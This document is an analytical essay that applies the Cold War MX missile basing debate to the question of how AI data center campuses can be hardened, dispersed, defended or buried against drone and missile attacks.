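The Yandex strikes are the closest publicly known case to an attack on AI training. Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train its language model, and Vladimir housed the third. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) relays an investigation by the Russian opposition outlet T-invariant, which found that all three had stopped. T-invariant claims that Yandex's outside-air cooling drew soot into the servers and caused short circuits. Cleaning the servers could take six months, and replacing the Nvidia A100 chips could take years under sanctions.

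None of this is independently confirmed, as volny.centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* notes, and Yandex has declined to say whether the attacks affected the supercomputers. If the account is right, smoke can ruin equipment that the blast never reached. Halls that cool their chips with liquid may draw in less outside air and so suffer less smoke damage.

The machines were also small by current standards. Their combined peak of about 70 petaflops implies roughly 3,600 A100s, which do about as much AI work as 1,200 H100s. That is less than a thousandth of the compute at Colossus 2.

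No country is known to have attacked a campus of that size. The Gulf sites were cloud data centers with other zones to fall back on, while a training run that fills a single campus has no backup site. However, a big campus could withstand a small warhead more easily, as long as firefighters didn't have to cut power to the whole site. Heavier missiles could do far more damage to each building than the drones did in March.

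## The MX missile: silos, shelters or movement

American planners spent more than a decade trying to protect a small number of very valuable MX missiles from Soviet warheads. Each MX weighed nearly 100 tons and carried ten nuclear warheads that could hit separate targets. The Air Force kept its older Minuteman missiles in underground silos, but by the late 1970s Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten those silos. Congress and the Defense Department therefore agreed to look for a safer way to base the MX. They considered shelters, submarines, aircraft, trains and trucks, but the Air Force eventually put 50 missiles in the old silos.

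### Why accuracy defeated the silo

A silo is a concrete shaft with a thick door on top. By most estimates, a Minuteman silo could withstand a blast pressure of up to 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi). According to *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983), a half-megaton warhead produces that pressure out to roughly 300 meters. In the simplest model, the warhead destroys any such silo within this distance, called its lethal radius, and none beyond it.

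The attacker's chance of success then depends on the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads land. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives the standard formula:

$$\text{kill probability} = 1 - 0.5^{(\text{lethal radius}/\text{CEP})^2}$$

If the CEP equals the lethal radius, the chance that a warhead destroys the silo is one half. With a lethal radius of 300 meters and a CEP of 200 meters, the chance is about 0.79. Cutting the CEP to 100 meters raises it to 0.998.

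Because the formula squares the ratio, halving the CEP quadruples the exponent. To get the same gain from a bigger bomb, an attacker would need about eight times the yield, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Accuracy therefore matters much more than explosive power. To cancel out one halving of the CEP, the defender must halve the lethal radius. By the blast equation that Snyder uses, this takes a silo about eight times as hard, for example 16,000 psi instead of 2,000 psi.

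These results are for a warhead that works perfectly, and Bunn and Tsipis thought American officials relied on them too heavily. They put the CEP of the best Soviet missiles at 250 meters, which gives a kill probability of 0.63 for one warhead and 0.86 for two. If a quarter of the missiles failed, two warheads per silo would destroy 72 percent of the silos. Bunn and Tsipis then varied one assumption at a time. A CEP 10 percent worse than on the test range reduced the figure to 66 percent, and silos 20 percent harder than expected reduced it to 68 percent. If every estimate turned out badly for the attacker, only 45 percent of the silos would be destroyed.

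No Soviet planner could have ruled that out. Nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, and even the United States based its main estimates of a new missile's accuracy on 25 to 30 test flights.

Better accuracy was bound to weaken the good argument Bunn and Tsipis made in 1983. At a CEP of 100 meters, a 10 percent error lowers the kill probability only from 0.998 to 0.994. *ICBM vulnerability*, a later review in the American Journal of Physics, concluded that American silos might still survive an attack at the time of writing but certainly would not by the mid-1990s.

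Conventional weapons now threaten silos too. Snyder calculates that American conventional cruise missiles, which have a CEP of less than 3 meters, would typically have a well over 90 percent chance of destroying a silo. The cruise missiles would burrow into the ground beside the silo and shake the missile inside hard enough to break it.

### Two hundred missiles among 4,600 shelters

In 1979 the Carter administration decided to hide the MX missiles instead of building stronger silos. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, is the most thorough account of the plan. The Air Force would build 4,600 concrete shelters in the desert valleys of Nevada and Utah, in 200 clusters of 23. Each cluster would hold one missile and 22 decoys. A truck about 200 feet long would move the missile and decoys among the shelters, so that the Soviets would have to attack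 all 23 shelters to be sure of destroying the missile.

A shelter had to survive explosions at the neighboring shelters, about a mile away, but not a direct hit, so it could be much weaker and cheaper than a silo. The Air Force could use even weaker shelters if it spaced them farther apart, but that would require more road and cable.

The plan assumed about 3,000 Soviet warheads. If each destroys the shelter it is aimed at with a probability of 0.85, the attack destroys 2,550 shelters, and the expected number of surviving missiles is:

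$$200 \times \frac{4{,}600 - 2{,}550}{4{,}600} \approx 89$$

The Soviets would have used 3,000 warheads to destroy 111 missiles carrying 1,110 warheads. If the missiles had been in ordinary silos, the Soviets would have needed at most two warheads to destroy each missile and the ten warheads it carried.

The calculation changes completely if the Soviets learn where the missiles are. They can then aim two warheads at each of the 200 occupied shelters, 400 in all, and a missile survives only if both fail:

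$$200 \times (1 - 0.85)^2 = 4.5$$

About 5 missiles would survive an attack less than a seventh as large.

### Keeping the location secret

The Air Force called the effort to hide the missiles "preservation of location uncertainty," and OTA considered it practically a new technology. A missile with its launching equipment weighed 500,000 pounds, so a truck carrying one would cause ground tremors that instruments could detect from miles away. The missile also gave off heat, traces of chemicals, and radiation from the plutonium in its warheads. Its metal disturbed the local magnetic field, and its mass very slightly altered the gravity nearby.

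Engineers could try to remove a sign that a missile was present, shield it, mask it with noise or copy it in the decoys. The decoys would weigh exactly as much as a loaded launcher and would probably need metal in the right places to produce the same magnetometer readings. Empty shelters would need dummy electrical loads, since a shelter with a missile would use 10 to 20 kilowatts.

The crews would have to take part in the deception. After maintenance, the truck would have to stop at every shelter in the cluster and either leave the missile or pretend to, taking the same time and using the same equipment at each one. Even a driver's casual conversation could help reveal where the missile was.

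The fence around each shelter would have enclosed only 2.5 acres, leaving nearly all of the land open to the public and making close-range spying a serious problem. Magnetic signatures weaken with the cube of distance, so they are more than a million times as strong at 100 feet as at two miles. OTA also worried about sensors buried in the roads, since a single one in the middle of a cluster could show which half held the missile.

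A leak of that kind is less dramatic than a list of all 200 locations, but it would still do great damage. If the Soviets had one such sensor in every cluster, they would need to attack only about 2,300 shelters. Their 3,000 warheads could hit all of these once and 700 of them a second time, which would cut the number of surviving missiles from 89 to about 22.

OTA pointed out that the Air Force probably would not have noticed a break in secrecy, and that even full-scale tests might have left doubts about whether the secret was safe. But a Soviet leader planning to attack 200 shelters and ignore the other 4,400 would have had to trust his spies completely, because a mistake would have left him facing most of the American missiles.

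### The race between shelters and warheads

Even perfect secrecy protects the missiles only while there are enough shelters. OTA estimated that by 1990 the Soviets could have up to 7,000 warheads to use against the MX if they kept building at their 1970s rate. With 4,600 shelters, they could aim one warhead at every shelter and a second at about half of them, leaving roughly 17 missiles. The table shows how much the system would have had to grow for about 100 missiles to survive, using the same 0.85 kill probability in each row.

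| Soviet warheads aimed at the MX | Shelters | Missiles | Surviving missiles | Cost to 2000 (billions of 1980 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (original plan) | 4,600 | 200 | 89 | 43.5 |
| 7,000 (possible by 1990) | 8,250 | 360 | 100 | 62.4 |
| 12,000 (possible by 1995) | 12,500 | 550 | 101 | 82.6 |

Between the first row and the second, the United States spends $18.9 billion to offset 4,000 Soviet warheads, or about $4.7 million per warhead. If the Soviets could add a warhead for less than that, the cost-exchange ratio would favor them. They probably could have added some cheaply, because their largest missiles were powerful enough to carry a larger number of smaller warheads.

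Timing was an even harder problem than cost. At the planned pace of about 100 shelters a month, the United States would not have reached 8,250 until 1992. Building 2,000 a year would have been fast enough, but the government would have had to commit to that pace by 1983 or 1984, before it had reliable evidence of what the Soviets were going to build. OTA judged that a partly built system with half as many shelters as the Soviets had warheads would be worth little more than single silos.

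If the United States had built shelters quickly enough, the Soviets might instead have decided that adding warheads was pointless, or spent their money on protecting their own missiles. The United States would then have already paid for extra shelters that turned out to be unnecessary.

The Army also proposed defending the shelters by hiding a small unit of nuclear-armed interceptors in each cluster. In an attack, the unit would break through the roof of its shelter and shoot down the first warhead aimed at the real missile. Because the Soviets wouldn't know which shelter held the missile, they would have to aim two warheads at each of the 23 shelters, so destroying one missile would take 46 warheads instead of 23. But the interceptor unit had to look exactly like the missile and the decoys from outside, and it had to work amid nuclear explosions about a mile away. Deploying it would also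 have broken the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

### Land and the people who lived on it

The Air Force chose Nevada and Utah partly because few people lived in the valleys, but the small population also made the plan more disruptive for residents. OTA expected 25,000 to 40,000 construction workers and a total influx of up to 250,000 people, who would overwhelm the schools, housing and services of small rural communities. It expected most of the well-paid work to go to newcomers with specialized skills.

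The shelters and roads would have covered about 200 square miles, but in a grid spread across a far larger area. Desert vegetation recovers very slowly, so OTA thought construction could ruin thousands of square miles of grazing land. Security patrols looking for hidden sensors would have kept disturbing the ground afterward. Secrecy could also have interfered with mining, since guards could mistake a prospector with a magnetometer for a spy. The plan also raised unresolved questions about grazing permits, oil leases and Native American land claims.

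The shelters would also have made the desert a target, because they would protect the missiles by drawing thousands of warheads onto it. OTA estimated that, depending largely on the wind, the fallout would add from less than 1 million to 5 million deaths to the 25 million to 50 million expected from a general attack on American nuclear forces.

The cost estimates left out social costs, which OTA thought could come to several billion dollars, and irrigation to help plants grow back, which could cost several billion more. Moving half the shelters to Texas and New Mexico would have eased the burden on each region for only 7 to 10 percent more, but the benefit would probably have disappeared if the system had to expand.

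In May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon church, to which most people in Utah belonged, publicly opposed the plan. President Reagan abandoned it that October. He had other objections to the program, which he had inherited from Carter, so local opposition was probably only part of the reason.

### The five modes that OTA considered feasible

OTA examined 11 ways of basing the MX and judged five feasible. It declined to recommend one because each had serious drawbacks and the choice depended on which drawbacks Congress could tolerate. Costs are in 1980 dollars and include operation until 2000.

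| Basing mode | Cost | Timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters | $43 billion, more if the Soviets add warheads | First missiles 1986–87; full system around 1990 | Useless if the secret gets out or there are too few shelters |
| Shelters with interceptors | $10–15 billion more than shelters alone | Around 1990 | Even harder to hide; conflicts with the 1972 treaty |
| Launching while under attack | Perhaps $20 billion less than shelters | From 1986; better warning systems by about 1990 | The president has minutes to decide, and a false alarm could start a war |
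| Small submarines | $39 billion | First around 1990; all by about 1994 | Slow to build; needs three more shipyards |
| Large aircraft | About $40 billion | Around 1990 | Needs immediate warning; planes must land within hours |

Under a launch-under-attack plan, the United States would leave the missiles in silos and fire them before the Soviet warheads arrived. This was cheap because it did nothing to protect the missiles. OTA thought the equipment could be made reliable but had less confidence in the arrangement as a whole, because the president would have to be reachable at all times and might have to decide before he knew what the Soviets were attacking.

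The aircraft plan called for about 75 wide-bodied jets, each carrying two missiles, to wait on runways in the middle of the country. If the planes took off immediately, the Soviets would have had to bombard about a million square miles of sky to destroy them. But missiles from Soviet submarines could reach the runways within 15 minutes, and after a few hours in the air the planes would need somewhere to land. Keeping them in the air constantly would have cost $80 billion to $100 billion over ten years. OTA also considered giving the planes more airfields than the Soviets could attack, and found that 4,600 airfields spaced 25 miles apart would fill the continental United States.

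Submarines did best in the study, at least on survival. OTA considered a fleet of 51 small submarines, each carrying four missiles, with about 28 at sea at any time within 1,500 nautical miles of the American coast. OTA could find no existing or foreseeable technology for attacking such a fleet effectively. Building more warheads would not have helped the Soviets, so the fleet's cost would not have risen with the threat, as the cost of shelters would have. The submarines would have arrived late, but each would have been safe as soon as it went to sea, while the shelters would have protected nothing until most were finished.

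The objections were mostly institutional. The Air Force opposed the idea, and the Navy showed little interest. The idea would also have put well over half of America's nuclear forces at sea, where a single Soviet breakthrough in finding submarines might have threatened all of them. That risk was real, but OTA had no evidence that such a breakthrough was coming.

### Dense Pack and deep basing

In November 1982 the Reagan administration proposed Dense Pack, a plan to put 100 MX missiles in 100 new silos so close together that attacking warheads would destroy one another, an effect planners called fratricide. A nuclear explosion gives off radiation that can ruin another warhead 800 meters away, and its updraft can hold a two-ton boulder in the air. An incoming warhead travels at about six kilometers per second, so hitting a pebble weighing a few grams would probably destroy it. According to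 Bunn and Tsipis, the larger debris could take up to 20 minutes to fall. A missile rises slowly from its silo and could pass through the cloud much more safely, so the United States might have had time to launch the surviving missiles.

Dense Pack needed much less land than the shelters, but it would work only if the silos were hard enough that one warhead could not destroy two of them and if fratricide worked as predicted. Nobody had demonstrated either. The attacker could also keep exploding warheads above the field at regular intervals to destroy missiles as they launched. Congress refused to pay for producing the missile until the administration had an acceptable basing plan.

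Deep basing would have put the missiles so far underground that no warhead could reach them. Getting them out after an attack would have been difficult because nuclear explosions would have churned up the ground above. OTA expected a launch to come several days after the order. The missiles could still have deterred an attack as a last reserve, but they could not have made the quick, precise strikes for which the Air Force wanted the MX.

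### The Scowcroft Commission

Reagan responded to the defeat of Dense Pack by appointing a bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser. In April 1983 the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, whose vulnerability had started the argument.

The commission argued that land-based missiles did not have to survive an attack on their own, because bombers and submarines would survive with them. It thought officials had been wrong to spend years looking for one missile and one basing mode that would be cheap, accurate, quick to deploy and able to survive alone. Improvements in Soviet accuracy had made that combination nearly impossible.

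Part of this argument was that the Soviets could surprise either the bombers or the land-based missiles, but probably not both. If they launched everything at once, missiles from submarines near the coast would hit American bomber bases more than 15 minutes before missiles from the Soviet Union hit the silos, and the president could fire the land-based missiles in between. If they delayed the submarine attack so that everything arrived together, the bombers would already have taken off.

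The commission also wanted the MX for reasons that had little to do with basing. The missile could destroy hardened Soviet targets, which existing American missiles mostly could not. The United States had already spent more than $5 billion on it, and the commission thought canceling it would make the country look irresolute and give up a bargaining chip in arms talks.

The commission thought the shelters in the Carter plan would have met the need for long-term survival "reasonably well." But local opposition was significant, and the commission doubted that the United States could add shelters more cheaply than the Soviets could add warheads.

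For the long term, the commission proposed a 15-ton missile with a single warhead. An attacker would have to use at least one warhead to destroy each missile, so a first strike would gain him nothing. The missile would also be light enough to move by truck. The commission wanted arms treaties to limit warheads instead of launchers, because limits on launchers encouraged both sides to put as many warheads as possible on each missile.

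The two recommendations conflicted, because the commission wanted to make individual targets less valuable but also proposed putting ten warheads in each MX silo. By Bunn and Tsipis's figures, an attack on all 1,000 Minuteman silos might use 2,000 Soviet warheads to destroy about 945 American ones if everything went badly for the attacker, or about half an American warhead for each Soviet one. An attack on 100 MX missiles in the same kind of silo would use 200 warheads to destroy 770, even allowing for bad luck and fratricide, or almost four for each Soviet one.

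OTA had already raised another objection in its discussion of launching under attack. If the United States deployed powerful new missiles that could not survive a first strike, the Soviets might suspect that it planned to use them first. The commission replied that 100 missiles were too few to destroy all the Soviet silos. That answered the fear of a disarming American strike, but the Soviets would still have an incentive to hit 100 such valuable targets early in a war.

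The commission was right that a country should judge its forces together, and its timing argument makes a successful surprise attack look very difficult. The argument shows that the United States could tolerate some vulnerable missiles, but not that these silos were a good place for the most valuable ones.

### Fifty missiles, and two plans for moving them

Congress accepted the compromise but in 1985 halved the silo deployment, limiting it to 50 missiles until the administration came up with a more survivable basing mode. The Air Force installed the 50 missiles in Wyoming between 1986 and 1988.

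The administration's next idea was rail garrison. Twenty-five trains, each carrying two MX missiles, would wait inside Air Force bases and move onto the national rail network in a crisis. The plan needed hardly any new land and would have kept nuclear missiles off the public railroads in peacetime. OTA had been doubtful about rail basing in 1981, citing accidents, sabotage and the difficulty of managing the force. Keeping the trains on bases reduced those problems but made survival depend on early warning. Sending the trains out during a crisis could also have looked like preparation for an attack.

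The small missile, nicknamed Midgetman, was to travel on a blast-resistant truck. Bunn and Tsipis describe a 550-kiloton explosion with a blast pressure of about 5 psi at five kilometers and 40 psi at 1.4 kilometers. One such warhead would destroy trucks that fail at 5 psi over about 79 square kilometers, but trucks that fail at 40 psi over only about 6. Because the Soviets would not know where the trucks were, hardening them would greatly increase the number of warheads needed for an attack. Covering a 10,000-square-kilometer military range would take at least 127 warheads against the weaker trucks and more than 1,600 against the stronger ones.

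Mobility was expensive, though, and putting one warhead on each missile meant buying more missiles, trucks and crews for the same number of warheads. President George H. W. Bush canceled the trains in 1991 and the small missile in 1992, as the Soviet threat collapsed. The 50 MX missiles stayed in their silos until the Air Force retired the last in 2005. The debate about silo vulnerability, in Snyder's words, was "mostly resolved by doing nothing." It helped that the United States always had submarines that the Soviets could not find.

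### Choosing among basing modes

The MX case suggests treating the hardening of a fixed site as temporary protection. It can be worth the money if the defender knows roughly how many years it will last and has a plan for what comes next. If an enemy's accuracy keeps improving, a wall that is adequate today will probably need to be several times stronger within a decade. Combining hardening with movement or concealment makes it last longer.

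A defender planning dispersal needs to know how quickly each side can add targets or weapons, as well as what each addition costs. The Carter plan would have required the United States to start building shelters years before it knew how many warheads the Soviets would have. Data centers have a similar problem, since an enemy could probably add drones or missiles faster than a country could build new campuses.

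Protection schemes also differ in how soon they start to work. A submarine was safe on its first patrol, but the first thousand shelters would have been nearly worthless against thousands of warheads. Similarly, a second AI compute site adds protection as soon as it can take over useful work on its own. If a dozen sites must all be running before any of them is useful, a government might pay for several years of construction without getting any safer.

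Concealment can multiply the value of a few real assets, but it fails suddenly, and the owner may not notice. Relying on a secret location would be risky for anything without a backup elsewhere.

Local consent has to be part of the design from the beginning. The Air Force treated the desert as empty, but OTA's account shows how much was already there. A dispersed system needs agreement from many communities, and people may be less willing to accept a data center once they understand that it is meant to give an enemy another target.

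The commission's case for smaller targets remains persuasive, even though the United States did not follow it. The country chose large missiles because they were cheaper, since ten warheads on one missile need only one expensive guidance system. AI companies likewise gain by concentrating their chips on enormous campuses. A government that wants its compute spread across smaller sites will probably have to cover the extra cost, because the companies have little reason to pay it.

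## Hardening a few AI campuses

Engineers could harden a missile silo by strengthening one shaft and one door. An AI campus can cover several square kilometers, and it depends on outdoor equipment and on supplies from far outside the site. Its owner therefore has to decide which parts to harden before deciding how strong to make them.

### From the chip hall to the power line

The chip hall is the easiest part to fortify because it needs few openings, and a thicker roof and walls would cost little compared with the equipment inside.

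The cooling system is harder to protect because its chillers and cooling towers need open air. Walls can shield them from the side, and a steel cage can cover them if it lets enough air through. If the cooling stops, the chips shut down within minutes but aren't damaged.

The substation's large, oil-filled transformers stand in the open. Ukraine has built concrete shelters around many of its grid transformers, so protection against drones and fragments is possible. Nobody can armor the transmission line, which may run for tens of kilometers. But crews can often repair a fallen tower in days, while a replacement for a large transformer can take a year or more to arrive. An attacker who wants a long outage would therefore probably choose the substation, even though the line is less protected. On-site gas turbines reduce the campus's reliance on the line, but they need a pipeline.

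Burying fiber-optic cable along several routes is cheap. If an attacker cuts all the cables, users lose access to the models, but a training run with its data on site could continue for a while.

Connor Martin makes a similar argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. He attributes the vulnerability of data centers to their size, their fixed locations and the way their systems depend on one another. A simple model shows why that dependence matters so much. If a campus needs every part to work, and the parts survive an attack independently, its chance of staying in operation is:

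$$P_{\text{campus}} = P_{\text{hall}} \times P_{\text{cooling}} \times P_{\text{power}} \times P_{\text{network}}$$

Suppose these chances are 0.95, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. The campus has a 30 percent chance of staying in operation. Making the hall indestructible raises that only to 32 percent. Adding a second substation, far enough away that the attacker must hit it separately, raises it to 45 percent, assuming either can carry the load alone.

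The model assumes that the attacker spreads his weapons over the whole campus, which favors the defender. An attacker who knows the site would aim them all at the power supply, and the strength of the hall would then make no difference. The campus is only as hard as its softest necessary part, although a part that crews can replace overnight matters less than one that takes a year.

### Which protection works against which weapon

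Most data centers are protected against attackers on the ground rather than weapons from the air. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) lists blast-proof windows, reinforced doors, fences and vehicle barriers, which guard against car bombs and intruders. A security consultant told Jones that missile attacks had "not been the top priority."

The table gives rough judgments for a campus with ordinary outdoor cooling and power equipment.

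| Weapon | Screens and nets | Walls and strong roofs | Burial of the hall | Air defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, a few kilograms of explosive | Good | Good | Good | Good, if the operator may legally use it |
| Long-range attack drone, about 50 kg | Partial | Good against near misses | Good | Good while ammunition lasts |
| Cruise missile, up to about 500 kg | Very little | Near misses only | Good | Possible, with better interceptors |
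| Ballistic missile | None | Near misses only | Good if deep enough | Possible but expensive |
| Deep-penetrating bomb | None | None | Depends on depth and rock | Must stop the aircraft first |
| Nuclear weapon | None | None | Only if very deep | A single miss is too many |

Burial protects the chips in these cases, but it leaves any cooling and power equipment on the surface exposed.

Autonomy Global's *Drone Threat to Data Centers* recommends tensioned cables over cooling equipment, mesh cages over generators and concrete around critical power equipment. Most of this needs no regulatory approval. A screen can stop a small drone outright. Against a larger one, it can at best set off the warhead a few meters early, and the extra distance weakens the blast. The cube-root rule for nuclear blasts applies here too. If a screen five meters from a chiller is adequate against a 50-kilogram warhead,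 a 500-kilogram warhead calls for:

$$5 \times 10^{1/3} \approx 11\ \text{meters}$$

A cage of that size around every chiller soon becomes a second building, and a missile may go straight through it anyway.

Electronic jamming is cheap but unreliable. Stokel-Walker points out in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that some newer drones use no radio control signals that a defender could jam. Aviation law also generally forbids private companies to jam drones or shoot them down without official permission.

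No campus on the surface can survive a nuclear weapon aimed at it. A country under nuclear attack would also have more urgent concerns than its data centers, so it makes sense to design fortifications to withstand conventional weapons.

### Air defense for five sites or fifty

Air defense has an advantage over concrete because it can protect the chillers, the substation and the hall together. It works in layers, with different weapons for different threats. Defence24's *Can the UAE protect its economy from missile and drone attacks?* explains that the UAE's THAAD batteries intercept ballistic missiles near the end of their flight but cannot replace weapons that shoot down low-flying drones. In October 2026 the US State Department approved a possible sale to the UAE of up to 10,000 kits that turn unguided 70-millimeter rockets into laser-guided ones, which could provide some of the defense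 against drones.

The package would cost about $1.04 billion, or $104,000 per kit with equipment and support. An Iranian Shahed-type long-range attack drone probably costs $20,000 to $50,000. The defender therefore spends more per shot than the attacker, which is tolerable when the drone is heading for a $2 billion building. Defence24 considers sustaining the defense a bigger problem, because defenders must keep enough of their best missiles for threats that cheaper weapons can't stop.

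Short-range rockets at one campus can't protect another a hundred kilometers away. If an attacker can send 200 drones at any site, and the defender fires two rockets at each drone, every site needs its own 400 rockets. That costs about $42 million per site, or $208 million for five campuses and $2.1 billion for fifty smaller ones. A Patriot battery, which can intercept cruise missiles and some ballistic missiles, costs roughly $1 billion with its missiles. The five largest campuses contain 4.4 gigawatts of computing hardware, worth about $167 billion by Epoch AI's rule of $38 billion per gigawatt. Five Patriot batteries would add about 3 percent to that cost. If the same hardware were spread across fifty distant sites, a battery for each would add 30 percent, and the world's factories would take years to supply them.

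Having only a few sites to defend therefore matters a lot for the most expensive weapons and fairly little for the cheap ones. But with fifty equal sites, an attacker who overwhelms one site's defense destroys 2 percent of the total compute, compared with 20 percent with five sites. The owner of many small sites can reasonably leave most of them without missile defenses.

In a small country such as the UAE, one long-range system, such as an early-warning aircraft or a THAAD battery, can help protect many sites. Jesse Marks, whose argument Jones summarizes, thinks AI facilities are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than the refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states already defend. In his view, the issue is whether governments will extend that protection to data centers. This is a fair point, but each site added leaves less protection for the others when an attacker fires at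 several at once.

A military base near an AI campus brings both protection and danger. In 2022, American forces at Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi, used Patriot missiles against two incoming missiles. Stargate UAE is being built near the base, which Iran has targeted during the 2026 war.

A defense that stops 95 percent of 200 drones still lets ten through, and single hits on Amazon's buildings caused outages lasting months. This is a reason to add screens and concrete as well, since walls that would fail against 200 hits may withstand ten.

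### What governments and operators have planned since March

The UAE is considering most of these measures. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), officials are adding drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment to the design for the 5-gigawatt campus. The design will probably also include blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. The first gigawatt will go ahead at the original site with some modifications. Some later facilities may go underground, and those holding the most sensitive data, such as military data, may go inside mountains.

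These details come from anonymous sources interviewed by Reuters, and the plan was not final in September. Reuters could not find out how much the changes would cost or how long they would take. G42, which leads the project, said only that it kept the specifics under review. EnterpriseAM reports that G42 and the Saudi AI company Humain have both announced plans to harden their infrastructure, but neither has explained how.

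Within weeks of the October strikes, Russia's digital ministry sent operators guidelines, apparently dated October 21, that recommend nets, jammers and camouflage for existing data centers. Cybernews' *Russian data centers seek cover from Ukraine's drones* reports that designers of new ones must protect cooling and power equipment, as well as server halls, from shock waves and shrapnel. The ministry has therefore recognized that a data center is only as well protected as its most vulnerable part. TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing* describes three categories of site, for strategic, economic and corporate use, but the protection each would receive is not public.

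Roman Chustuzian, a Russian investor quoted by TechRadar, puts the added cost of protective measures and redundant connections at 5 to 10 percent of a facility. He considers this clearly better than losing 87 percent of its value and months of service. But the owner pays for protection whether or not an attack comes. At 10 percent, perfect protection pays for itself only if the chance of such a loss over the facility's life exceeds:

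$$\frac{10}{87} \approx 11\%$$

If the measures prevent only half of the losses, the threshold is 23 percent. A Russian operator in late 2026 could easily believe the risk is that high, but a company in Iowa probably wouldn't.

Private air defense is at an early stage. Alexei Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, told Vesti.ru's *ЦОДы под прицелом* that Russia had only recently relaxed its ban on private companies using such technology, and that these companies had no specialists to operate it. The San Francisco startup Impact Drones has announced autonomous interceptor drones for data centers, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026), but the announcement is little evidence of how well the drones will work.

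### Would burial take a decade and hundreds of billions?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that burying data centers could not reliably protect a state's bid for AI dominance. Its premise is that data centers above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles. That is too strong, since Ukraine has shot down some of Russia's Kinzhal missiles with Patriots, but no existing defense could be counted on to stop a large salvo.

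They argue against burial partly because construction could take three to five times as long as for a standard data center, and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. They give no source or calculation for either figure. They also argue that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much more complex than cooling a small underground site, and that later increasing the number of chips tenfold would be prohibitively difficult. Rivals, they add, could sabotage the project during construction, recruit insiders, hack it, or threaten something else that the state values.

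The only independent estimate here comes from Larry Hall, who owns the bunker company Survival Condo. He told Jones that an underground, nuclear-hardened data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as a new surface building. He expected construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three above ground. His figures are probably too optimistic for a huge campus, because he sells bunkers and most of his clients want something smaller than an average data center. Even so, based on his figures, it seems far from certain that a hardened campus would take three to five times as long to build as a surface one, or six to ten years if the surface campus takes two.

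The cost claim depends on which costs are included. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion, of which land, buildings and utility works make up $12 billion. If burial doubled that $12 billion, a gigawatt would cost $50 billion, about a third more, and a 5-gigawatt campus would cost $250 billion instead of $190 billion. That total is in the hundreds of billions, but most of it would pay for chips that the owner would have bought anyway. A 1-gigawatt campus would reach $200 billion only if burial made the land, buildings and utility works more than 14 times as expensive.

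Underground data centers already work on a modest scale. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put them in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. Norway's Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former mineral mine and uses cold water from a fjord. Such sites are much smaller than the leading AI campuses, and many use space that someone else had already paid to excavate.

Hydropower stations have been built underground on a larger scale. Quebec's Robert-Bourassa station has a capacity of about 5,600 megawatts, and its turbines stand in a cavern more than 130 meters underground. Engineers have therefore known for decades how to excavate enormous halls and bring gigawatts of electricity out of them. A data center of the same power would have to remove far more heat, because it turns practically all of its power into heat, while a hydroelectric generator loses perhaps 1 or 2 percent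 that way.

The flow of coolant needed to remove heat is the power divided by the coolant's heat capacity and its rise in temperature. For one gigawatt and water that warms by 10°C:

$$\frac{10^9\ \text{W}}{4{,}186\ \text{J/(kg·°C)} \times 10\ \text{°C}} \approx 24{,}000\ \text{kg/s}$$

That is 24 cubic meters of water a second. Flowing at three meters per second, it would fit through a pipe a little over three meters wide, and a second pipe would carry it back. Removing the same heat with air that warms by 15°C would take about 55,000 cubic meters a second, which at ten meters per second would require a shaft opening the size of a soccer field. Water cooling is feasible underground, but the water must release its heat somewhere. Cooling towers on the surface would again be exposed to attack. A tunnel to the sea or a deep lake would be much harder to destroy, but needing one limits where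 a well-protected site can go.

Openings are also a weakness against penetrating bombs. In June 2025 American B-2 bombers attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies under a mountain, by dropping twelve 13-ton bombs on two ventilation shafts. An AI campus would produce far more heat than an enrichment plant and need larger connections to the surface. Iran has no comparable bomber, so a mountain in the UAE might give good protection against Iran, but a similar hall in China could be attacked by the same American aircraft.

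Oleksandr Olshansky, whose company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data center to a Russian attack in September, considers deep burial unrealistic. He told Stokel-Walker that his company had roughly doubled its computing capacity, with reserves in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, and that the strike affected only about one customer in 20. His experience is good evidence that spare capacity elsewhere can protect hosting companies, but a developer with one giant training cluster can't so easily afford a second.

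### New chips in an old bunker

The argument about later expansion is the most persuasive part of the case against burial. If the single-site power record keeps doubling every ten months, it will grow about twelvefold in three years:

$$2^{36/10} \approx 12$$

An underground campus the size of today's largest would open at about a twelfth the size of its largest competitor. The owner could dig more halls later, which is easier in a big mine than in a purpose-built bunker. But the owner would also have to expand the power lines, water tunnels and access roads, and new openings might weaken the existing protection.

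Chips also wear out or become uncompetitive long before the concrete around them wears out. A 1-gigawatt hall with racks drawing 100 kilowatts each holds about 10,000 racks, so replacing them every five years means bringing in five or six a day, which is manageable. The greater difficulty is that new racks may not suit the old hall. A hall built for air-cooled racks can't take today's liquid-cooled ones without modification, and Nvidia has announced plans for racks of about 600 kilowatts. A hall whose cables and pipes can't be upgraded could run only one of these for every six 100-kilowatt racks, leaving most of the floor empty.

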